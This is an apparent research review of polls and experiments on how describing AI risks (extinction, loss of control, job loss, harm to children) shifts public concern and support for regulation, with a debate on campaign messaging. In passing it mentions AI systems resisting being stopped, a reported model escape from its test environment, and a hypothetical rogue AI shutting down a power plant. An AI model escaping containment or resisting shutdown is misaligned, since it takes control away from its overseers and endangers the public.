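A rough calculation shows how the two effects could trade off. Suppose the total concern a claim produces equals the share of people who believe it multiplied by how bad they think the outcome would be. Using the Yahoo/YouGov figures, the claims break even when losing control is this fraction as bad as destruction:

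53 ÷ 63 ≈ 0.84

The warning about losing control produces more concern only if people think that outcome would be more than 84% as bad as the destruction of humanity. If they think it would be only half as bad, the warning about destruction produces much more concern. Real concern doesn't follow such a simple formula, but the example shows that a modest difference in how bad the outcomes seem would cancel out a ten-point advantage in belief.

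Clearer Thinking unintentionally came close to testing this. It randomly gave about half its participants a short definition of each issue and the other half a longer description as well. For superintelligence, the short definition mentioned only AI that might shape civilization in harmful ways, while the longer description added that it could mean "the end of all life on earth". But Travis M. reports only the longer descriptions' average effect across all 16 issues, which was 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4 and not statistically significant. The longer description of superintelligence also explained why such a system might seize resources and resist being stopped, so even a separate result for that issue would not isolate the effect of mentioning extinction.

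## Does the description of the risk change support for regulation?

Warnings about AI tend to raise support for regulation slightly. People's answers depend far more on which policy a pollster offers and what the alternative is. Most of the randomized evidence concerns job loss, bias and other present harms, so it can't show whether warnings about extinction would raise support more.

One reason for the small effects is that most Americans already want more regulation. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens from February and March. In it, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount, and 8% said too much. Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) said "too little".

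A message can't raise the share of people who give a particular answer by much if most people already give it. Survey researchers call this a ceiling effect. If 65% of people already said "too little", a warning that persuaded one in ten of the rest would raise the share by 3.5 points. If 84% already said so, the same warning would add only 1.6 points. An experiment with 1,000 people in each of two groups would probably miss both changes, since its margin of error for the difference would be about four points. A warning might also make existing supporters feel more strongly, but a question with only two or three answers wouldn't detect that.

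The Annenberg results might seem to suggest that making people more pessimistic would work well. Among those who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country, 83% said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive one. But something else, such as distrust of large companies, could lead people to both opinions. Even if pessimism caused the whole difference, a message would have to move a lot of people to matter. Of those who expected AI's impact to be equally positive and negative, 57% already said the government had done too little. If a message turned a tenth of all Americans from that view to the most pessimistic one, total support would rise by this much:

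0.1 × (83 − 57) = 2.6 points

### Warnings about present harms

An experiment published in the journal *Science Communication* in 2025 found that reading about AI's risks changed people's expectations of AI much more than their views on regulation. In May 2024, the researchers gave Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on either AI's benefits or its risks. Both articles covered the same topics, including jobs, health care, public safety and education. On education, the positive article promised lessons tailored to each student, while the negative one warned that students might no longer learn to write. A control group read only a short definition of AI.

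On seven-point scales, the negative article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points and their support for developing it by 0.67. It raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21. The positive article improved expectations by 0.40 points but did not significantly change views on regulation.

A ceiling effect may partly explain this, because people who had already rated regulation a six or seven had little room to move up. People can also come to think worse of AI without trusting the federal government to fix it.

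One weakness of the comparison with the control group is that the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that could not apply to people who had no article to read. This left 877 readers of the negative article, 829 readers of the positive one and 1,330 people in the control group. Patient readers may take regulation more seriously than other people do. However, the positive article's readers went through the same filter and showed no significant rise in support, which is somewhat reassuring.

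A larger experiment found a clearer effect. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of three statements about automation and AI by a fictional politician. They then asked everyone whether politicians should intervene, and 64% of the control group said yes.

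| Statement | What the politician predicted | Effect on the share wanting intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Fewer jobs and worse working conditions | +6.7 points |
| Balanced | An uncertain mix of gains and losses | +4.0 points |
| Optimistic | Higher productivity and new jobs | −2.6 points |

A rise of 6.7 points is equivalent to winning over nearly a fifth of the 36% who would not otherwise have said yes. A message can therefore have a visible effect even when about two thirds of people would say yes without it, so ceiling effects can't be the only reason other experiments found so little effect.

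But each statement also included a promise. The pessimistic politician promised to protect workers from AI, the optimistic one to promote the technology, and the balanced one to do both. Some people may have been responding to the promise instead of the predicted harm.

The effect was also much less clear when people chose from a list of specific policies. All three statements slightly increased support for constraints on big technology companies, redistribution and education, by similar amounts, even though the optimistic statement had made people less likely to want any intervention at all. Some of this increase may come from reading about the subject and answering questions on it, since the control group read nothing. But support for taxing robots was higher among readers of the pessimistic statement than among readers of the optimistic one.

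Battiston and colleagues also asked whether people would sign a petition on Change.org, with one petition to match each statement. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by 3.0 and 3.5 points, but the pessimistic one, in which a politician warned about job losses, had no significant effect. The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is therefore too broad.

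The effect on policy views may not have lasted. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no significant differences between the groups. With roughly 750 people per group, the follow-up would probably have detected an effect of 6.7 points but could easily have missed one of two or three points. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of Germany's government, which both happened between the surveys, may also have obscured any effect of a short statement about AI.

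#### Nearer, more personal or more hopeful

In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults to test whether a harm matters more to people if it seems close, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, teachers and nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group received no information about timing.

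Support for retraining programs, a universal basic income and other responses hardly changed. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing a job, perhaps because people found it more credible than the earlier dates. Each group had about 600 people, so a change of a few points could have gone undetected. The experiment is better evidence about the effect of a warning's date than about the effect of the warning itself, but it offers little reason to think that an earlier date would increase support for new policies.

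Showing people that AI can do their own work may have more effect. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), who showed workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for traditional redistribution. Workers who see AI do their job may prefer restricting it to raising benefits for people who lose work.

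Good news about AI can lower support for regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. Ceiling effects don't limit such messages, because high support has plenty of room to fall. Campaigns for regulation may therefore need to put some of their effort into keeping existing support.

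Researchers have also varied how they describe a single harm. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on experiments with 7,867 US adults, conducted between July 2022 and March 2023. Most participants read a short message about AI, usually about bias, before answering questions about policy and other subjects. Some messages appealed to fairness, rights or justice, some held the government responsible, and others described a better future. The policies included letting citizens sue over harm from AI products and requiring companies to check their systems for bias every year.

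FrameWorks recommends explaining how people can design AI to reduce bias and serve the public, rather than telling stories about corporate interests and inevitable harms. This fits with the Oxford dissertation on fear and hope, in which the hopeful article raised support for a federal regulator at least as much as the fearful one did.

The FrameWorks experiments are less informative about which risk to mention. Many of the messages also called for regulation or corporate accountability, so readers saw the harm and the remedy together. The second experiment divided 2,931 people among 12 messages and a control group, or about 225 per group if the groups were equal. A message would have needed to shift average support by nearly a fifth of a standard deviation to reach significance. FrameWorks used a significance threshold of 0.05 for each comparison, so if none of the 12 messages affected policy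 support, the chance of at least one false positive was up to 46%.

### Warnings that mention extinction

There is much less evidence on whether mentioning extinction changes support for regulation. An early experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, gave some participants one sentence saying that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Of these, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no such sentence and 59% of those who read a positive one. Menacing pictures of AI from films made no difference.

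The three-point fall is small, but a single sentence is a weak test of framing. The sentence also mixed extinction with less severe dangers, and opposing AI's development is not the same as supporting its regulation.

Warnings about catastrophe can raise support for regulation, as the Oxford experiment found, and so can warnings about job losses, as Battiston and colleagues found. We can't tell from these two studies which kind of warning raises support more, because they used different questions, countries and lengths of text.

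Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are better suited to this comparison because they tested headlines about both kinds of risk with the same questions. But their article reports the results on AI governance and on a petition for responsible AI development only in its appendix.

Even these results might not settle the question, because the study that asked about governance had only about 750 people in each of four groups. If 65% of one group supported a policy, another group's support would have to be about five points higher or lower for the difference to be statistically significant. The effects of the two kinds of headline could easily differ by less than that.

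### Which risks do people call a good reason to stop?

In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 2,000 US adults read a description of "superhuman AI" and then rated six risks as reasons not to develop it. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for an AI pause, published the survey.

| Risk of superhuman AI | Called it a good reason not to develop the technology |
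|---|---|
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66% |
| AI systems becoming impossible to control | 66% |
| AI replacing human decision-making | 65% |
| Concentration of power in whoever creates it | 65% |
| Systems improving beyond human intervention | 64% |
| Transformation of human society and values | 61% |

Extinction, loss of control and the replacement of human decision-making scored within a point of each other. The same people also rated the risks of "expert-level AI", meaning AI that would match skilled professionals. Among them, 61% called mass unemployment a good reason not to develop it, and 63% said the same of a massive concentration of wealth and power.

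These small gaps suggest that many people have a general view of whether to build advanced AI and apply it to whichever risk a pollster names. But the gaps may also be small because people rating a list of dangers fall into giving the same answer to each, which couldn't happen if each person saw only one danger.

The answer options may have confused some people too. About 23% called extinction a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some of them presumably thought extinction too unlikely to worry about, but others may have chosen "bad" because extinction would be bad. The share who called a risk a bad reason was between 20% and 25% for all 12 risks of the two kinds of AI, as we might expect if some people misread the scale.

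Answers varied much more between people than between risks. Among those who knew the most about what current AI can do, 79% called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew the least. Teaching people about AI would not necessarily close this 31-point gap, because the best-informed group was also older and more educated, and people who know little about AI may be more likely to misread the question or answer "not sure".

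### Changing the policy instead of the risk

Answers vary much more when pollsters change the policy than when they change the description of the risk. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely US voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78% (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

| Question (paraphrased) | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
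|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation? | 78% | 8% |
| Support mandatory safety testing before release? | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities? | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch? | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review? | 65% | 22% |
| Support a formal review process before release? | 65% | 19% |
| Standards led by government or by companies? | 62% | 24% |
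| Support federal national-security testing? | 59% | 23% |

The eight "framings", as the institute calls them, differ mainly in the policy they offer and the alternative to it, and only slightly in the danger they mention. They are good evidence that a majority supports oversight across many wordings, but they don't test whether describing the risk differently changes that support.

In the survey, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. This statement combines two claims, so a voter who agreed with only one had no good answer. It was also presented without an alternative, which tends to produce high agreement. Two other statements in the same format had similar support, with 86% agreeing that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans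 until they can show they control it. Without a matching statement about extinction or job losses, we can't say how much of the 84% is due to the words "losing control".

The AI Policy Institute is not a neutral pollster. Its *New Polling* (2026) describes the institute's purpose as educating policymakers and the public about the urgent need for oversight to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence, and the institute has a sister advocacy organization. The poll's answer options may favor oversight. For instance, the mandatory standards included preventing the use of AI to make biological weapons, while the option of no regulation left users responsible for illegal activity. Someone who favors light regulation might instead have offered voters the option of relying on existing laws against fraud and negligence. Still, the institute published its full wording, and Annenberg's results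 also point to a clear majority for more regulation.

#### How support for a data-center ban fell by 19 points

The institute's questions about local data centers show how much an alternative can matter. The wording of the ban was the same in both of these pairings:

| Alternative to a ban | Ban | Allow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Data centers with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |

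Support for the ban fell by 19 points, a third of its level in the first pairing. The share who would allow the data center rose by 26 points, with a net 19 points coming from people who had supported the ban and seven from people who had been unsure.

Voters could produce this result without changing their minds about data centers. A voter who likes a regulated data center best, a ban second and an unregulated data center least would choose the ban in the first pairing and reject it in the second. The same voters seem to have answered both questions. If so, at least 19% switched away from the ban in this way.

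A third question supports this reading. When voters chose between the two kinds of data center, 73% preferred the one with guardrails and 6% the one without. But the guardrails included safety and security requirements, transparency, protection against extreme risks and help for workers, such as retraining. We can't tell whether the voters who gave up the ban cared about catastrophe, jobs or something else on the list.

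Support for a ban depends on what the alternative is, so neither 57% nor 38% is the true level. A few months earlier, Annenberg asked about new data centers in people's own areas without naming an alternative, so respondents had to imagine the rules for themselves. In that survey, 49% were opposed, 21% were in favor and 30% were neutral.

The same change had an even larger effect on support for banning AI systems more powerful than today's. Voters chose a temporary ban over no regulation by 63% to 17%, but when the alternative was mandatory standards, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Quoting either the 63% or the 21% alone as the level of support for a ban would leave out most of what the survey found.

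#### Choosing between whole policies

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Participants chose between hypothetical policy proposals with randomly combined features. The proposals aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

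People chose proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. That gap was about four times as large as the gaps between options for who would write the rules and where they would apply. Even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of a seven-point rating scale, so people seemed to like most kinds of regulation.

The study did not test different descriptions of the risk. Everyone answered questions about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, after reading a balanced account of the benefits and dangers of each. Their preference for safety was about equally strong in all three areas, but their views on who should be in charge varied more. They preferred governments to technology firms in policing and warfare but had no clear preference in the workplace, and their preference for international rules was strongest for warfare.

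This is some evidence that people want safety first whether the danger is an unfair manager or an autonomous weapon. People who saw AI as riskier also preferred safety more strongly, but Lundgren and Tallberg did not randomly assign those beliefs, so their results don't show that a frightening message would strengthen the preference.

### Superintelligence and pauses

The results of polls about superintelligence also depend on the answer options. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 64% of adults wanted superhuman AI either never developed or developed only after it was confirmed to be safe and controllable, but only 30% wanted it never developed. Roughly half of the apparent opposition was therefore conditional, and might disappear if people became convinced that the technology was safe.

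The firm asked a simpler question in late September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The 58% is not directly comparable with the 30% who were outright opposed a year earlier, because someone who would accept superintelligence only with proof of safety could reasonably say they oppose companies building it now. The second poll also covered registered voters instead of all adults, and came just after that month's warnings from AI leaders.

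People often support several policies that would be hard to carry out together. In the 2025 survey, nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe, so at least a third supported both. Regulating AI like software was also among the three most popular approaches. Some people who supported both a pause and regulated development may see the pause as a first step, but others probably agreed with whatever sounded cautious. Questions that make people choose between policies are a better guide to what they would prefer in practice.

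Support for a pause varied less across differently worded polls in 2023. In a national survey of 2,444 adults, 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, while other polls found support between 58% and 61%. The surveys also differed in their samples and answer options, so we can't attribute the gap of seven to ten points to wording alone. Supporters outnumbered opponents in all of them.

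### Does the policy matter more than the risk?

The description of the risk seems to change support for regulation. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the largest effect of a warning was 6.7 points, while changing the alternative to a ban moved support by 19 points for data centers and 42 points for advanced AI. These numbers measure different things, because a warning can change what people think of a policy, while a new alternative can change their choice even if their opinion of every policy stays the same.

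If legislators are considering only a ban, most voters may support it without much persuasion. If opponents then propose mandatory standards, a message that adds a few points of support will not make up for the supporters who switch to standards. A campaigner who wants a ban would have to explain why standards are not enough, which is harder than arguing that AI is dangerous. A campaigner who wants standards may benefit if a ban is also proposed, since standards did well against it.

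A message also may not need to focus on a single risk. The script in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) began with people's current concerns about AI, moved on to catastrophic risks and then made the case for regulation. But it is harder for researchers to tell which part of a combined message works.

A direct test would randomly vary both the risk and the policy. Some people would read about extinction, others about permanent loss of control and others about job losses. Each group would then choose between a ban, mandatory standards and no new rules. If about 65% of people support a policy, researchers would need around 4,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two messages. Comparing three descriptions of the risk with a control group would therefore take about 16,000 people, more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their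 three studies combined.

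## Which messages do people say would move them to act?

When Americans choose between messages about AI, they favor warnings about jobs and children and rank warnings about existential risk last. The main evidence is the MaxDiff test by Trippenbach and colleagues, who wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Their test is good evidence of which messages people prefer, but much weaker evidence of what would get them to act.

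### Jobs and children first, existential risk last

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed members of five online panels on October 20 and 21, 2025. The survey included 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also scored well, and the scores of the three messages on that theme were the closest together. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored moderately well. People more often picked messages on the other three themes as the least compelling, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

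The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. That age group probably contained only 100 to 150 people, so its ranking could be due to chance. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, while messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

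Neither present harms nor future catastrophes consistently ranked higher. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about mental health and inequality, even though chatbots are already affecting some people's mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that international tensions raised the scores for weapons. Recent news may have helped the messages about children too, since a widely reported teenage suicide had caused a surge in searches for "AI suicide" two months earlier. The ranking could be different now, after the warnings of September 2026.

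### How MaxDiff scoring works

With 1,063 people each answering 15 questions about four randomly chosen messages, the number of times a message appeared on someone's screen was:

1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 in total, or about 3,540 per message

A simple score for each message is:

(times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown

Scores run from −1, for a message that people pick as worst every time they see it, to +1, for one they always pick as best. If everyone chose at random, each message would be best about 885 times and worst about 885 times, for a score of zero. Here are three invented results:

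| Message | Shown | Best | Worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,540 | 1,240 | 530 | +0.20 |
| B | 3,540 | 354 | 354 | 0.00 |
| C | 3,540 | 885 | 1,593 | −0.20 |

Every question produces one best and one worst message, so the 18 scores must average about zero. Some messages will score below zero even if all of them would persuade people.

Suppose four messages would raise the share of people who sign a petition by 8, 7, 6 and 5 percentage points, and respondents rank them correctly. They would pick the 5-point message as worst every time, and it would score −1. It would also score −1 if the first three messages had no effect and the fourth made people less likely to sign. Only a comparison with people who saw no message could distinguish these cases. The experiments with control groups generally found that warnings about existential risk raised concern, so that theme can rank last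 here and still have an effect.

The score also doesn't show how much people disagree about a message. In the table, C scores lower than B, but people picked it as best two and a half times as often. A politician who wants to avoid annoying anyone might prefer B, while an organizer looking for a few hundred committed volunteers might do better with C, because it matters little that many other people dislike it.

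#### Three messages are too few to judge a theme

The test measured individual messages quite precisely. With about 3,540 showings, the standard error of a score near zero is between 0.01 and 0.02, before allowing for weighting. The exact figure depends on how consistently each person responds to the same message.

But a campaigner choosing a theme needs to know how other messages on that theme would do, and the test included only three of each. The results for mental health show how much this matters. One of its messages was "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", which people disliked. Without it, the other two averaged zero, so this one sentence accounts for the theme's entire negative score. If it had scored −0.6, for instance, the theme's average would have been:

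(0 + 0 − 0.6) ÷ 3 = −0.2

Suppose that messages on any one theme typically vary by 0.2 around the theme's true average. The difference between two themes, each represented by three messages, would then have this standard error:

√(0.2²/3 + 0.2²/3) ≈ 0.16

Two equally good themes could easily end up 0.3 apart because the writers happened to draft better messages for one. Testing 20 or 30 messages per theme would help a lot, but surveying more people wouldn't fix the problem. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few of the possible messages, but still conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public".

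#### Saying and doing

People may also be wrong about what would move them to act. Graham and Coppock found that people often misjudge how information has affected their views, and predicting how it would affect their behavior is probably no easier.

Battiston and colleagues' experiment on job loss shows how much stated intentions can differ from actions. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign one of three petitions about automation and AI, but only about 3% of the sample signed when they could click through to Change.org at the end of the survey. The inconvenience of signing probably contributed to the drop, since the polling company would not allow the link to appear next to the question.

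The petitions also ranked differently among people who actually signed. In the control group, 17% said they would sign the pessimistic petition, which called for protecting workers, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one. The balanced petition therefore drew about 36% of those who said they would sign. Among actual signers, it drew 52% and the pessimistic petition 36%. The signers came from the whole sample, including people who had read a politician's statement, but the statements' effects can explain only two or three points of the balanced petition's 16-point rise. Survey answers may be a poor guide even to which message will get the most signatures.

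### Why might existential risk rank last?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations based on research about other subjects. They acknowledge that they didn't directly test any of these explanations.

The first explanation, based on terror management theory, is that people react defensively to reminders of death. But messages about weapons of mass destruction should also remind people of death, and they did moderately well. The missing experiment comparing extinction with loss of control would test this explanation better.

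The second is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year will be 32 times as large after five years. Someone who sees it double in the first year and assumes it will keep growing by the same amount each year will expect it to be only six times as large. If AI's abilities are growing exponentially, people who make this mistake about AI will think dangerous systems are further away than they are. The survey did not test this, and the same mistake should make people underestimate future job losses too.

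The third explanation is a lack of personal stakes, since a parent can more easily picture a child confiding in a chatbot than the end of humanity. This explanation fits the ranking best, but people without children also ranked messages about children second. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own work as a political issue, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs might therefore lead people to retrain instead of calling their representative.

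In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, a warning about job losses raised demand for government intervention without significantly changing how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. Their concern seems to have been for society rather than for themselves.

#### Can a distant risk feel personal?

If a lack of personal stakes is the problem, campaigners might be able to make a distant risk feel closer without switching to a different risk. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two preregistered experiments, one on cuts to science funding and one on cyberattacks against satellites. Participants spent about six minutes writing a story in which the event affected their own lives, while a language model suggested how to continue. In the first experiment, for example, they wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts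 to training grants.

One comparison group read a story on the same topic, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how many standard deviations higher the personal story group scored than each of these groups.

| Topic and comparison group | How close the risk felt | Support for policy |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, read a story | +0.36 | +0.16 |
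| Science funding, unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite attacks, read a story | +0.38 | +0.54 |
| Satellite attacks, unrelated writing | +0.90 | +0.67 |

Writing a personal story made both risks feel closer, by similar amounts. Its effect on policy views was large for satellites but small for science funding. Part of this difference may come from the questions, since Ashkinaze and colleagues measured policy views with two questions in the first experiment and seven sliders in the second. They chose the sliders partly to avoid ceiling effects. People may also hold firmer views on science funding.

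Neither experiment was about AI risk, and extinction may be harder to turn into a story about one's everyday life. But people can feel close to a risk they have never experienced, so existential risk need not always feel remote. The results also give campaigners reason to doubt that making a message feel personal will change what people support.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study in which people found stories about groups of victims more vivid than stories about one identifiable victim. The study's statistical model suggests that vividness explained the link between the type of victim and people's concern. That would favor messages about existential risk, which threatens everyone, if the writer can describe it concretely.

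### From present problems to future ones

Dial tests by Engagious suggest that a single script can lead an audience to take catastrophic risk seriously. The firm tested scripts in July and August 2026 on groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It expected that it would have to address people's existing worries first to earn their trust. The script it recommends opens with lost jobs, data centers, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then describes the OpenAI model's escape from its test environment, followed by future dangers and finally specific regulations.

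Engagious added this incident in August, after executives' warnings had failed to persuade conservatives in July. Liberals had found those warnings fairly convincing. Most August participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

The new argument that AI is dehumanizing may also have made people more receptive to what followed. It did much better than the July argument it replaced, that AI makes people dumber. The July argument did poorly because AI users didn't think AI had made *them* dumber.

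It is also unclear why the executives' warnings failed. Conservatives may not have believed AI was dangerous, or may have distrusted the people saying so. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (May 2026) quoted Elon Musk calling AI an existential risk and comparing its danger with that of nuclear warheads. Many respondents took the warning seriously, but a majority didn't trust Musk to manage the risk. Campaigners could therefore cite an executive's warning as an admission of danger without asking people to trust the executive.

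Engagious doesn't report trying the future dangers first, so its tests can't show that the order mattered. The incident might have been just as effective if it had come first.

Participants supported all six policies in the July script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The firm's recommended version of the script includes government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

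#### When people don't have to choose

Forced choices can make two messages look further apart than they are. In a survey for the Institute for Family Studies (Toscano and Stone 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*), voters said whether AI companies should face major fines or other penalties in each of five situations. Support was 70% if an AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 69% if one went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 43% if one gave bad homework help. When voters could say yes to both, about as many supported penalties over the rogue AI as over the teenager's suicide.

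The result suggests that a concrete description of an out-of-control AI system doesn't necessarily make voters lose interest. But a power cut is far less severe than extinction, and people who want a company punished after a disaster may not want to campaign beforehand.

Toscano and Stone also ran a voting experiment in which they told people about a Democratic or Republican candidate in their district who took one of three randomly chosen positions on AI. Making companies liable for harm to children was the one that helped candidates, with both Trump and Harris voters. This supports the idea that protecting children is popular with voters, but none of the candidates talked about extinction, so the experiment can't show which risk would win more votes. Toscano and Stone also caution against taking people's reports of how they would vote too literally.

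### What should campaigners lead with?

Some people who worry about extinction think campaigners should start with everyday harms. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer in *The AI safety movement needs normies* that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers would draw crowds that talk of extinction would not. In March 2026, a march in San Francisco against the race to build AI attracted a couple of hundred people at most. An Effective Altruism Forum post has the same advice as its title, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

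Trippenbach and colleagues explain how this might also reduce catastrophic risk. Public anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to laws requiring safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same rules and expertise against more dangerous systems. But lawmakers might instead settle for age limits on chatbots, which would do little about an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues accept this risk and argue that campaigners have to deliberately connect chatbot harms to catastrophic risk.

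The main opponents of this approach are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, they criticize people who hide their fear of superintelligence and talk about job loss or data centers' water use instead. They object first that this is dishonest and that audiences are good at noticing, because someone arguing about a problem they consider secondary will often sound slightly off.

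In MIRI's essay on courage, Soares applies this to the California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom vetoed. Soares had advised its drafters to say much more clearly that AI could cause extinction. The bill mainly required companies to file annual safety reports, and Soares thinks this made the danger hard to believe. In his view, people who expected everyone to die would surely ask for more than paperwork. One drafter concluded the opposite, that a milder bill might have passed. Soares concedes that the veto fits both views.

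Soares also describes a dinner where other guests cautiously suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. An elected official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could begin within three years. The story shows that advocates can underestimate their audience, but not how often they do, and Soares chose it because it supported his point. In the same essay, Soares says that members of Congress who praised the book privately would not endorse it publicly.

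Neither side can settle how likely extinction is by finding a popular message, because the likelihood doesn't depend on how people ranked extinction in a survey or how well a blunt book sold. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, a poor ranking is a reason to explain it better, but if they are wrong, a more persuasive version of their message would mislead people more effectively.

The two sides also disagree less than it seems, because Yudkowsky and Soares object to replacing talk of extinction with talk of everyday harms, and the Engagious script covers both. A campaigner who cares about both children's safety and extinction can honestly begin with either. The charge of dishonesty applies to someone who doesn't much care about data centers' water use but brings it up because it polls well.

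Averages for the whole public may also be a poor guide to which messages recruit activists. Sherman, who now recommends side roads, became involved after reading an article in *Time* in which Yudkowsky predicted that everyone on Earth would die. This is only one case, but a movement can grow from a small minority who find a message gripping, even if most people would rank it last.

Moving people too strongly has risks. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a man who had reportedly written about existential risk from AI. Transformer suggests that advocates had raised the alarm before building a movement that could channel people's fear into politics. It also points out that decades of dire climate warnings have not produced comparable violence against oil executives. We can't conclude from a single attack that the message was to blame.

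Others doubt that a popular movement would help, whichever message it used. The commentator Anton Leicht warns in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that safety advocates are mobilizing forces they can't control. According to Transformer, he thinks a broad movement would eventually drop extinction risk for more popular causes and could damage experts' credibility. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* also finds little in common among striking Hollywood writers, residents fighting a data center and researchers who study superintelligence.

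The right message therefore depends partly on the policy. Focus group participants supported incident reports and a kill switch without worrying about catastrophe, so a campaign for those measures may not need to mention extinction. A campaign to stop companies from building superintelligence has more reason to mention extinction, because a company could make its chatbots safe for children and still build superintelligence.

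## How far can results from these studies be trusted outside the survey?

An experiment can correctly measure how a warning about AI affected its participants and still poorly predict the warning's effect in a newspaper or a campaign. Most differences between a survey and ordinary life make messages look more powerful than they are, though a few make them look weaker.

### Forced attention

Survey participants are paid to read a warning, but outside the survey many people would never see it or would scroll past it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, ran an ad on Meta offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (fewer than 1%) went on to write at least two statements.

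Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared persuasion inside and outside a survey. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. For one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in a survey, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

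Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. In the first group, 40% never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If the chatbot didn't affect those people, its average effect on the rest was:

0.034 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

This is still only about a sixth of the survey conversation's effect. The everyday chatbot mentioned basic income in passing, while the survey conversation was entirely about it and people answered right afterwards.

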